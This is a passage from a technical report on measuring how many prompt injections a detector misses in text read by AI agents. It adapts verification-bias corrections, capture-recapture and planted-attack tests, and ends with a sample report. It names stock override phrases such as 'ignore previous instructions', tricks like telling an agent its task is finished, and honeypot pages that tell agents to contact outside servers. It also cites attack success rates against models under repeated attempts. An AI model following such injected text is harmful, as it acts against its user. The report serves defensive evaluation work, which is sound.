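Scanner results influenced the malicious labels in both the ClawHub data and SkillVetBench. In the extreme case, a company reviews only the items its detector flags, so it never learns of the attacks the detector missed.

Doctors usually order a biopsy only after a suspicious screening test, so they seldom learn which patients with normal results were ill. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias.

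### Correcting for unreviewed items

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan misses 5 of 55 cancers, an FNR of 9%.

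But the biopsies covered three quarters of the abnormal scans and only a tenth of the normal ones. The standard correction, published by Begg and Greenes in 1983, scales the number of cancers found in each group up to the group's full size. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the corrected FNR is 50/117, or 43%.

For a detector, the calculation is

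- caught attacks = flagged items × (attacks found / flagged items reviewed)
- missed attacks = passed items × (attacks found / passed items reviewed)
- FNR = missed attacks / (missed attacks + caught attacks)

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 items and flags 2,000. Reviewers read all 2,000 and confirm 1,500 attacks. They also read a random 3,000 of the 998,000 passed items and find three attacks. Each represents about 333 passed items, so the estimated number of misses is 998 and the FNR is 998/2,498, or about 40%. Without this scaling, the reviewers would have calculated 3/1,503, or 0.2%.

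The estimate is very imprecise because it depends on so few attacks:

| Attacks found in 3,000 passed items | Estimated misses | Estimated FNR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | up to 40% |
| 1 | 333 | 18% | 1% to 55% |
| 3 | 998 | 40% | 12% to 66% |
| 6 | 1,996 | 57% | 33% to 74% |

The limit in the first row comes from the "rule of three". If a random sample of *n* items contains no attacks, the share of attacks in the whole group is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 1 in 1,000, so the group could still contain up to about 1,000 misses.

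If reviewers read ten times as many passed items and found 30 attacks, the interval would narrow to between 31% and 49%. To show that the FNR is below 5%, they would have to read about 38,000 passed items without finding an attack.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published medical studies. In one study of 435 women, the researchers found no cases that a cervical cancer test had missed, so they reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate an interval by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't help here because if the data contain no misses, the resamples won't either.

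The correction also depends on how reviewers choose the passed items. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, state the key assumption that the chance of being checked may depend on the test results but not directly on whether the person is ill. Studies usually meet this assumption by checking a random share of the people with negative results.

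In their own prostate cancer study, 221 of 403 men had normal results on all three screening tests, but only one of the 221 had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged something on his scan. The correction applies his result to the other 220, so it estimates that either none or all of them had a missed cancer. The correction hardly changed the sensitivities, so his biopsy was presumably negative.

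Operators of detectors can easily break the same assumption. If reviewers receive passed items because a user complained or an agent did something odd, the sample will contain far more attacks than a random one, and scaling it up would greatly overstate the misses. Operators should investigate such cases but keep them out of the random sample.

Random sampling works in the example because attacks are fairly common, at about 1 in 400 items. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in only about one in 124,000 pages in Common Crawl. At that rate, a million pages would include about eight with injections. Even if the detector missed all eight, a random sample of 3,000 pages would have only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

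### Sampling by score

Reviewers can use their time better by dividing the passed items into score bands and taking a random sample from each. They read a larger share of the bands where they expect more attacks, then scale each band up separately. Here is how they might divide the same 3,000 reviews:

| Score | Passed items | Reviewed | Attacks found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 8,000 | 500 | 12 | 192 |
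| 0.01 to 0.1 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
| Below 0.01 | 900,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 600 |
| Total | 998,000 | 3,000 | 15 | 972 |

The estimated FNR is 972/2,472, or 39%. Most of the estimated misses come from the one attack that reviewers find among the 1,500 items they read in the lowest band. Skipping that band would lower the estimate to 20%.

Reviewing the lowest band is essential because detectors can give attacks very low scores. The missed attacks in Biswas's tests had average scores below 0.01, so most of them would fall into this band, along with nearly all the benign items. If reviewers had found two attacks there instead of one, the estimated FNR would be 51%.

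Prostate cancer screening is a real example. Cronin and Vickers examined a study in which men usually had a biopsy only if a blood test showed a high level of a protein called PSA. Among men under 60, the researchers found no cancers at the lowest PSA levels, so their correction put the number missed there at zero. Using results from another trial, in which men had biopsies whatever their PSA level, Cronin and Vickers estimated that well over 100 of the roughly 2,300 men with the lowest levels had cancer.

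When the detector confidently passes most of the attacks it misses, operators can group the passed items by something other than its score. Suppose a second detector flags 5,000 of the 998,000 passed items. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged items and find 160 attacks, then read 2,000 of the other 993,000 and find none. The estimate is 800 misses, an FNR of 35%.

Using a second detector to help reviewers find misses raises the lower limit on the FNR to about 32%, compared with 12% for simple random sampling. But it can't show that few misses remain. The 993,000 items that neither detector flagged could contain up to about 1,500 attacks, so the upper limit is still about 60%.

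### Capture–recapture

Researchers can estimate how many attacks two detectors both missed by looking at how many they both caught, compared with how many each caught. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

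Suppose that detector A finds 120 confirmed attacks, detector B finds 80, and 40 of these are the same. A caught half of B's attacks. If B's attacks are a fair sample of all attacks, A catches about half of them too, so its 120 imply a total of 240. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives as

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

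In this example, the estimated total is 120 × 80 / 40 = 240 attacks. A caught 120 of them, so its estimated FNR is 50%. The two detectors together found 160 attacks, of which A missed 40. An evaluator who treated those 160 as the full list would calculate an FNR of 25%.

In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins used the method to estimate how much phishing there was on the internet from two sets of reports.

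Reviewers have to confirm the attacks before anyone applies the formula. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, static analysis flagged 4,434, and both flagged 586. Treating every flagged skill as an attack would give an estimate of about 39,500 malicious skills, well over half of the marketplace. Most of those flags may be false alarms, and two scanners that raise false alarms for different reasons will seldom flag the same skills, which inflates the estimate.

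*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method. For detectors, they are roughly these:

- Whether A finds an attack doesn't affect the chance that B finds it.
- The evaluator can tell when both have found the same attack.
- Every attack has the same chance of being found by a given detector.
- Both detectors screen the same set of items.

The second and fourth conditions are easy to meet if both detectors run on the same traffic. The other two are usually false, because some attacks are harder than others for both detectors. Suppose that the attacks in the example belong to two families:

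| Attacks | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 100 | 60 | 38 | 158 |
| Ordinary wording | 20 | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| Calculated separately, then added | 120 | 80 | 40 | 358 |
| Calculated together | 120 | 80 | 40 | 240 |

Estimating each family separately raises A's FNR from 50% to 66%, although the second family's total is unreliable because only two of its attacks were caught by both detectors. Neither calculation includes attacks that both detectors always miss. If there were 160 such attacks in addition to the 240, the three counts would be the same, but A's true FNR would be 70%.

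Two detectors that share blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. They are likely to share them when developers have trained both on the same public datasets or built both on the same language model. A scanner for malicious programs and a scanner for malicious instructions may instead catch so few of the same attacks that the formula gives too high a total.

Among the agent skills that Etteib and colleagues reviewed, their attention-based detector found 109 malicious ones, the judge reading full skills found 81, and both found 59 of the same skills. The formula estimates about 150 malicious skills in total, compared with the 131 they confirmed. Using this estimate raises the detector's FNR from 17% to 27% and the judge's from 38% to 46%. Since both methods use the same judge, even these higher rates are probably too low.

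Adding a third detector lets researchers test for some of this dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because researchers can't tell from only two whether they depend on each other. With three detectors, each attack that at least one of them finds falls into one of seven groups, such as "found by A and C but not B". Statisticians fit a model to the seven counts and use it to estimate an eighth, the number of attacks that no detector found. The model can allow for two detectors tending to find the same attacks, but not for a blind spot that all three share, because the attacks they all miss aren't in any of the seven counts.

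### Estimates from many detectors' votes

Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, use the verdicts of VirusTotal's engines to estimate each engine's FNR without knowing which files are malicious. They begin by treating the majority vote as the truth:

estimated FNR of an engine = files it passed that the majority flagged / all files that the majority flagged

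They then calculate how much errors in the majority vote distort this estimate, and adjust for them. The method assumes that the engines err independently and that every malicious file is equally hard for a given engine. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold, since an engine can detect some types of malware better than others.

A majority vote works well only if most engines catch most attacks. Du and colleagues calculate that the vote is almost perfect with at least 20 engines that each miss fewer than 20% of malicious files, or at least 50 that each miss 30%. If every engine misses half or more, adding engines doesn't help.

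Prompt-injection detectors often miss too many attacks for a majority vote to work. In Liu's comparison, 15 of the 17 detectors and judges missed more than half of the BIPIA attacks at an FPR of 1%. A majority vote would therefore label most of those attacks benign, and PIGuard, which caught 95% of them, would appear to raise many false alarms.

### Attacks collected by phrase

A search for typical attack phrases is also a detector, with its own unknown FNR. Testing another detector on the search results shows how often it misses attacks that contain those phrases, but not how often it misses attacks the search didn't find.

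Khodayari and colleagues took their phrases from research papers, industry reports, blog posts and published demonstrations, then generated variants by swapping verbs, targets and identities. Detector developers read the same literature, so their training data probably contain many of the same phrases. A detector is therefore likely to do better on this collection than on the attacks the researchers did not find.

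The search also affects which kinds of injection appear common. In the collection, 99% of the injections are orders for the model to abandon its task, but many of the search phrases were orders of that kind, such as "ignore previous instructions". The 99% figure therefore reflects the choice of search phrases at least as much as the mix of injections on the web.

Using a trained detector to collect the attacks would have replaced this bias with another, since the collection would leave out any attacks the detector missed. Khodayari and colleagues rejected this approach because running a detector on more than a billion pages would take too much computing power.

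A second search that ignores wording could measure how many injections the search phrases miss. About 87% of the injections were invisible to readers, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest using invisibility as a sign of an injection. Researchers could read all the hidden text on a random sample of pages that contain it. Most of it would be harmless, because websites also hide menus and pop-ups.

Suppose this second search found 100 injections and only 60 of them contained a phrase from the list. Capture–recapture would then estimate that the phrases find about 60% of all injections, so the 15,387 known ones would imply a total of about 25,600. Both searches would still miss visible injections written in ordinary words.

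### Which instructions count as attacks

The FNR also depends on what the evaluator counts as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues counted any text that works as an instruction to an AI model or agent, but not text that quotes or describes such an instruction. Their collection therefore includes the 4,093 injections meant to protect data and the 3,096 meant to identify bots.

Some injections have both purposes, so these two groups together make up between 27% and 47% of the collection. A vendor might reasonably decide that a website may forbid training on its text or test whether a visitor is a machine. If the vendor's detector let all of these texts through and caught the rest, its FNR would be between 27% and 47% under the researchers' definition and zero under the vendor's.

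A definition based on the author's intent would exclude these defensive texts, but it can be hard to apply. The collection includes 598 "honeypot" injections, which site owners use to catch bots by telling an AI visitor to do something that reveals it is a bot, such as contacting an outside address. But an agent that contacts an unknown server because a web page told it to is a security problem for its user, whatever the site owner's motive.

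A definition based on the user's interests would count a text as an attack if following it would make the agent act against the user's wishes or abandon the task. This suits a detector that protects agents, but it means the same sentence can be an attack in one task and harmless in another. An instruction not to copy a page's text matters little to an agent checking opening hours, but it could stop an agent whose user has permission to archive the page. Reviewers would therefore need to see the user's request as well as the text.

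### When reviewers make mistakes or disagree

Reviewers make mistakes too, and attacks are so rare among passed items that a few mistakes can change the result. In the first example, a random sample of 3,000 passed items contained three attacks. A reviewer who wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 benign items as an attack would add about three more, raising the estimated FNR from 40% to 57%. A reviewer who instead overlooks one of the three real attacks would lower the estimate from 40% to 31%.

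Checking for false positives takes little work because a second person only has to read the few items that the first labeled as attacks. To find overlooked attacks, the second person has to read the whole sample without seeing the first person's labels. Capture–recapture can then estimate how many attacks both people missed, as it does for detectors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the method for two inspectors who each overlook some defects.

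If one reviewer finds 30 attacks, another finds 24, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 36. The first reviewer therefore missed about 6 attacks, and both reviewers missed about 2. The true total could be higher, because the same well-written attack may fool both reviewers.

The web study did less double-checking than this. Two reviewers worked on separate parts of the data, and the researchers cross-checked 200 randomly chosen entries from each part, about 1% of the 31,206 matches. They discussed disagreements until they agreed. To save time, they also gave the same label to similar matches, such as those with the same surrounding page code and topic, so a mistake about one match could spread to a whole group.

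An item's label can remain doubtful even after reviewers agree on it through discussion. Etteib and colleagues left about a third of the skills they reviewed in a disputed category. An evaluator can calculate the FNR twice, once counting disputed items as attacks and once counting them as benign. Suppose the reviewers in the first example also disputed 200 of the flagged items and two of the passed ones. The FNR would be 40% with the disputed items counted as benign and 49% with them counted as attacks. The two passed items account for the whole rise, because each represents 333 others.

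### Counting copies

Many attacks are copies, so the FNR also depends on whether copies are counted separately. The most common template in the web collection, an instruction to return a certain number of random numbers, accounts for 3,504 of the 15,387 injections. A detector that missed only this template would have an FNR of 23% by instance but 0.3% by template, since there are 363 templates.

Counting affected pages or hosts gives different results again. Each row shows the FNR of a detector that misses one template and nothing else, assuming that the affected pages and hosts have no other injections:

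| Template missed | By instance | By page | By host | By template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return some random numbers | 22.8% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 9.5% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Repeat a fixed text indefinitely | 6.6% | 8.7% | 49.9% | 0.3% |

The story template appears 1,463 times but on only two hosts. The repeated text appears about once on each of 1,018 hosts, half the hosts in the collection.

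Counting instances is the best way to estimate how often an agent will meet an attack the detector misses, provided the collection resembles what the agent reads. Counting templates is better for judging how many kinds of attack the detector can handle. Copies on one host probably come from one author, so the number of hosts is closer to the number of attackers, although one person can run many hosts.

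Copies also make an FNR look more precise than it is. If a detector gives every copy of a template the same verdict, 3,504 copies provide only one observation. Statisticians measure this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where each *w* is a template's share of all the instances. With 100 equally common templates, the result is 100. In the web collection, a few templates are so common that the result is below 12. The 15,387 injections would therefore give an FNR by instance about as precise as one from a dozen unrelated attacks.

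Copies affect capture–recapture too. If two detectors both catch a thousand copies of one template, their overlap grows by a thousand, and the estimated number of missed attacks falls. Weaver and Collins dealt with this by grouping phishing attempts that behaved similarly and treating each group as one scam.

Any grouping needs a rule. For web addresses, Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* counts several reports as one attack if they have the same hostname and target and are dated within seven days of each other. For prompt injections, Khodayari and colleagues grouped texts by the words they share, but attacks worded quite differently can still use the same trick.

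*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working injections and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection followed the injection in 19 tasks, and the other copy did so in 11.

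The test was small, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition: once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured wording, and one tool could pass by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An FNR measured on thousands of such attacks could therefore reflect the detector's response to only a few tricks.

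### Planting known attacks

An operator can plant known attacks in live traffic and count how many the detector misses. The operator knows the exact total, and the estimate is much more precise than searching for misses would give for the same effort. If a detector misses 60 of 300 planted attacks, its FNR on them is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 25%.

Planted attacks can also reveal faults that a test on stored text would not. For example, the system might cut off long documents before the detector reads them, or a new tool might send its output to the agent without screening. The operator has to make sure the agent can't act on an attack that gets through, for instance by running the test on a copy of the traffic with the agent's tools disabled. The operator could also make the attacks harmless, but some detectors react mainly to harmful wording, so this could make the measured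 FNR too high.

The false negative rate applies only to attacks like the planted ones. If the operator takes them from public benchmarks, the detector's training data may already contain them. If an automated tool generates them, many may be the same trick in different words. A fixed set also can't show how real attackers adapt to the detector.

Operators can partly correct for the mix by planting attacks from each family separately. If the detector misses a share FNR of the planted attacks in a family, then

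estimated real attacks in the family = real attacks caught / (1 − FNR)

Suppose that of the 1,500 attacks caught in the first example, 1,400 use stock phrases and 100 use ordinary words. The detector misses 5% of planted attacks that use stock phrases and 90% of those that use ordinary words. The estimated totals are 1,400/0.95 = 1,474 and 100/0.10 = 1,000. Of these 2,474 attacks, the detector missed 974, so its FNR is 39%.

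A small error in the higher miss rate can change the result a lot. If the detector really missed 95% of attacks in ordinary words, there would be 2,000 such attacks instead of 1,000, and the overall FNR would be 57%. If the detector has never caught a real attack from some family, the formula gives zero attacks for that family even if thousands have got through.

Known attacks can also be used to test the reviewers. An operator can mix 50 of them into the random sample of passed items without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers find 40, they overlook about 20% of attacks, so the three real attacks they found would imply about 3/0.8 = 3.75 in the sample. The estimated FNR then rises from 40% to 45%. This correction works only if the planted attacks are about as hard to recognise as the real ones. The real attacks in that sample have already got past the detector, so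 they may be harder.

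## How should a false negative rate for agent-facing text be reported?

An FNR is of little use to another company unless the report explains which text, attacks and threshold produced it. For a detector that screens agent-facing text (web pages, emails, tool outputs and anything else an agent reads while working), a report should state:

- the detector's version, and the form in which it receives the text
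- the unit it scores, which may be a passage, a document, a tool output or a whole task
- where the text came from, and when
- which texts count as attacks, and who labelled them
- the threshold, and how and when the evaluator chose it
- the FPR at that threshold on the agent's own benign text
- the FNR for each attack family and delivery route, with counts and 95% intervals
- any overlap between the test and the detector's training data
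- how many missed attacks work on the model behind the detector, and how many benign tasks the detector blocks
- how the results change when an attacker tries repeatedly

### Reasons for the items

The FNR can differ severalfold depending on whether it is measured per passage or per email. Suppose each email in a test set repeats an injected instruction in three passages, and a detector catches half of the passages, for an FNR of 50% per passage. If the system blocks an email whenever the detector flags any passage, and the three results are independent, the FNR per email is 12.5%. The report has to give the FPR for the same unit as the FNR.

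The source of the text matters because a detector can do well on most subjects and badly on one. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained several detectors and tested them on unfamiliar text. One, based on the small language model DistilBERT, caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% in the code area. The dates also matter because attackers change their methods.

A threshold means little without the exact version of the detector. When Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times with different random seeds, the threshold that gave the highest F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A report should also state whether the evaluator chose the threshold before the test or by using the test data.

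Liu recommends measuring the false positive rate on the agent's own tool outputs, and Shire and Kim's results support using an agent's own text. In their tests, a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data flagged about a third of the benign, security-related texts taken from public collections. Shire and Kim picked these texts to provoke false alarms, so an ordinary agent's text would probably cause fewer. Training on extra benign examples that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on the difficult texts they had prepared themselves, but left many on the texts from public collections.

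Attack success rates can differ as much between delivery routes as between attack families. VentureBeat describes results from the system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment but worked on 17.8% of single attempts when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. For the newer Opus 4.8, a later VentureBeat article says an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of attempts in a coding environment. The newer model isn't necessarily worse, because the two tests may have used different attacks. A report has to describe its attacks well enough for readers to notice such differences.

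Some developers disclose overlap between their test and training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a new detector, reports 99.9% recall on a Russian set of injections, but notes that the training data included part of the set, so the figure is not an independent estimate. On another test set, excluding the contaminated category lowered recall only from 80.6% to 78.4%, though this also removed a whole family of attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a much larger fall in performance, 57.2%, when one of ten safety guardrails was tested on new prompts, and suggests contamination as a possible cause.

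A report should explain how the evaluator generated the test data, even if none of it appears in the training set, because a search for copied text won't find every superficial difference between attacks and benign cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for signs that an agent has already been hijacked. In both of its benchmarks, surface content was nearly enough to separate the attacks from the benign cases. In AgentDojo, that content was a fixed set of attack strings.

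### What medical reporting standards already require

Medical researchers have had a checklist for this since well before prompt injection existed. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) has 30 items, and more than 300 journals endorse it. Many of the items have a direct equivalent for detectors:

| STARD item | Equivalent for a detector |
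|---|---|
| Setting, location and dates | Where and when the agent read the text |
| Cut-offs, marked as prespecified or exploratory | The threshold, and whether the evaluator chose it before the test |
| Whether the people judging the true diagnosis knew the test result | Whether reviewers saw the detector's score |
| Severity among the ill, and other diagnoses among the rest | Attack families, and kinds of benign text |
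| Indeterminate results | Disputed items |
| Cross-tabulation of results | Counts of caught attacks, missed attacks, false alarms and correctly passed items |
| Estimates with their precision | FNR and FPR with 95% intervals |
| Adverse events from the test | Benign tasks that the detector blocked |

The item on what the judges knew is easy to overlook. A reviewer who sees that a detector gave an email a score of 0.001 may read the email less carefully and miss the attack too, which would make the FNR look lower than it is.

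*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to software that learns from data. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a checklist that one research team filled in for its own study, the new version has 40 items, 14 of them specific to AI. A checklist for prompt injection would also need an item on repeated attempts, which STARD lacks because medical tests don't face an adversary trying to evade detection.

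The EQUATOR Network warns that readers can't use STARD, a reporting checklist, to judge whether a study was well designed. An evaluator who tests only attacks from the detector's training data could fill in every item honestly and still report an FNR that is useless for predicting misses in live traffic.

### Model cards and guardrail documentation

The model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's published description of the model, reports recall at an FPR of 1%, which corresponds to an FNR of 2.5% for the 86M version and 11.3% for the 22M version. The attacks came from a proprietary dataset, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's work. In Liu's tests at the same FPR, the two versions missed 31% and 39% of AgentDojo's attacks.

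Outsiders can't check figures from a private dataset. Meta's card gives the 86M version an AUROC of 0.998, while Meta's paper on the toolkit gives 0.98. The difference may just be a typo, but readers can't find out. Shire and Kim make the same complaint about the model cards of ProtectAI v2 and another DeBERTa detector, whose developers also report results on private test sets. Shire and Kim froze their own test sets and published a checksum (a digital fingerprint) for each, so that anyone can confirm they are using the same data.

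Mozilla.ai goes further in its guardrail software documentation. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they have the same dataset revision, labels, metric, threshold policy and test software. A separate field records whether the detector was trained on the dataset. If every vendor followed these rules, readers could no longer compare an F1 at a threshold of 0.5 with an F1 at the best threshold as if they were the same measure.

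The documentation doesn't yet follow its own rules. The page on *PIGuard* has five results, all with the dataset revision "unspecified". It has a contamination warning for NotInject but none for the two BIPIA results, although Liu found BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. The page also has no intervals and no results on tool outputs.

The missing confidence intervals would be wide. The page gives a recall of 0.955357 on Gandalf, a collection of prompts from a game in which players try to get a password out of a model. That equals 107/112, so the test probably contained 112 attacks, of which PIGuard missed five. The FNR is 4.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%, which is too wide to justify reporting recall to six decimal places.

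### One threshold for sixteen benchmarks

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluates a commercial detector of the same name. The paper is the vendor's own preprint, so it deserves some caution, but reports more of the necessary details than most. Goehausen and Sousa criticise other vendors for tuning the threshold separately on each dataset or not disclosing it. For their own detector, they chose one threshold for an FPR of at most 1% and used it on all 16 of their public benchmarks (12,111 texts).

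At that threshold, the FNR was 4.6% with all the attacks pooled and 7.3% when averaged across datasets. The second figure is higher because the detector did worse on some of the smaller datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the pooled FNR fell to 1.1%, but the FPR rose to 4.2%. Publishing the results at both thresholds lets a customer see how many extra false alarms the lower FNR would bring.

Goehausen and Sousa also found that FPR was the metric their competitors published least often. One competitor, Lakera, advertises an FPR as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. Goehausen and Sousa trace this figure to an internal benchmark and calibration for each customer, so a new customer can't assume the same rate.

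Goehausen and Sousa's headline FNR still isn't an FNR for agent-facing text. Only 12.6% of the texts came from benchmarks of indirect injection, and every text fit into a single segment, so the test had no long documents. They also trained and tested the detector on random parts of the same 16 datasets, which usually gives better results than holding out a whole dataset, as Fomin showed with his probes. When they held out each dataset in turn, the result on one benchmark was well below the average.

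The paper reports F1 instead of recall for several datasets. On BIPIA, with 125 texts, the F1 was 80.2%. With that score, the detector could have missed anywhere from none of the attacks, if all its errors were false alarms, to 33% of them, if none were. Readers therefore can't calculate the FNR for emails and tables from the F1 alone.

The description of the threshold is also inconsistent. It was chosen on the same held-out predictions that supply the headline results according to one passage, but on separate data according to another. With more than 12,000 texts and only one threshold, the choice of data probably has little effect on the results. A bigger problem for customers is that their product has been trained further on internal data, so its FNR may differ from the published one.

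### Pairing the FNR with harm

An FNR counts every miss equally, whether the text asks for a bird noise or for the user's passwords, and whether or not the agent would obey. The share of attacks that get through and work is

FNR × share of missed attacks that work

Suppose two detectors each screen the same 1,000 attacks. Detector A misses 100, of which 10 work on the agent's model. Detector B misses 50, of which 25 work. B has half the FNR but lets through two and a half times as many successful attacks. The evaluator has to run the missed attacks on the model, because the success rate for all attacks might not apply to the missed ones, even though it roughly did for two of the detectors Biswas tested.

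Anthropic tested safeguards for its browser agent against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Without the model-alone figure, a reader might have credited the older safeguards with most of the protection, although they lowered the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

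A success rate for the whole system can't replace the FNR. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that Meta's toolkit cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but the toolkit also monitors the agent's reasoning, so the drop doesn't show how much the detector contributed. Shire and Kim define a successful attack as one that passes the detector, to separate the detector's errors from the model's. If an operator later changes the model, the FNR still applies, and only the success rate of the missed attacks has to be measured again.

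The report should also include the share of benign tasks that the detector blocks, which in Liu's tests was often about twice the share of outputs it flagged. Meta's card reports how many attacks each detector prevents on AgentDojo when the agent loses 3% of its usefulness. This compares detectors more fairly than a fixed FPR does, although a detector that causes a 3% loss on AgentDojo may cause a different loss on a user's email.

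### When an attacker tries repeatedly

If each attempt is independent, the chance that a detector misses at least one of *n* attacks is

1 − (1 − FNR)^n

If a detector has an FNR of 5%, the probability that it misses at least one of 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The expected number of misses is 20 × 0.05 = 1, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The 64% does depend on independence, which is rare in practice. Consider three attackers who face the same detector:

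- One sends the same text 20 times. Most detectors give identical text an identical score, so the chance of a miss stays at 5%.
- Another picks 20 unrelated attacks at random from the test population. The chance is 64%.
- The last knows of 20 equally common attack families and sends one attack from each. If the detector catches 19 families completely and misses the other completely, its FNR is 5%, but one of the 20 attacks is certain to get through.

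Published results for whole models also depart from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) compares rates after 1 and 15. These are rates at which attacks worked, not detector FNRs, but the calculation is the same:

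| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The reported rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest after 100 attempts or more. This is probably because some targets are compromised early, while others resist nearly every attempt. An operator who used the formula to extrapolate from a single attempt would overestimate the risk in these cases, but relying on the single-attempt rate alone would underestimate it far more, since the rate rose from 4.7% to 63% with repeated attempts. A report should therefore give the rates measured at several attempt counts and state those counts.

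An FNR measured on fixed attacks is a lower bound on the FNR against attackers who adapt, because they can keep changing an attack until the detector misses it.

### An example report

The report below is for an invented agent that reads a company's incoming email, drafts replies and adds calendar events. "Live" marks entries from the company's traffic, "test" marks entries from attacks the security team planted in a copy of the mail system, and "setting" marks choices made in advance. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

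| Entry | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Version 3.1, given the plain text of each email and its attachments | Setting |
| Unit | One email with its attachments, scored by its highest-scoring passage | Setting |
| Definition of an attack | Text that would make the agent act against its user's wishes if the agent followed it | Setting |
| Population | 400,000 emails received from 1 to 30 September 2026 | Live |
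| Threshold | 0.62, chosen in August for an FPR of 0.5% on 20,000 benign emails | Live |
| Flagged emails | 2,400, of which reviewers confirmed 300 as attacks | Live |
| FPR | 0.53% (0.50% to 0.55%) | Live |
| Passed emails reviewed | 4,000 of 397,600, chosen at random and read without the scores; 1 attack found | Live |
| Overall FNR | 25% (1% to 65%) | Live |
| Disputed emails | 40 flagged emails, counted as benign; counting them as attacks gives an FNR of 23% | Live |
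| FNR, explicit override in the email body | 8 of 200, 4% (2% to 8%) | Test |
| FNR, explicit override in an attachment | 30 of 200, 15% (11% to 21%) | Test |
| FNR, ordinary request in the email body | 110 of 200, 55% (48% to 62%) | Test |
| FNR, ordinary request in an attachment | 140 of 200, 70% (63% to 76%) | Test |
| Training overlap | Unknown, as the vendor has not published its data; FNR of 28% on 400 published attacks and 44% on 400 written after the detector's release | Test |
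| Missed attacks that worked | 36 of 288, 12.5% (9% to 17%) | Test |
| Attacks that worked with no detector | 88 of 800, 11% | Test |
| Benign tasks blocked | 1,800 of 60,000, 3.0% (2.9% to 3.1%) | Live |
| Automated attacker, 100 simulated tasks | Succeeded on 5 after one attempt and 29 after 20 | Test |

The detector's overall FNR in the test is 288/800, or 36%, but that figure depends on the team's choice to plant equal numbers of attacks in the four groups. A vendor who tested only explicit overrides in email bodies could have advertised an FNR of 4%. The live FNR of 25% reflects the real mix of attacks, but it is based on a single missed attack, and its interval is too wide to rule out either a very good detector or a poor one.

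The detector missed 28% of the published attacks and 44% of the new ones. Both sets have the same mix of families and routes, so the gap may mean that the detector was trained on some of the published attacks. The detector also looks slightly worse when harm is considered, since it caught 64% of the planted attacks but stopped only 59% (52 of 88) of those that would have worked.

### Objections to reporting this much

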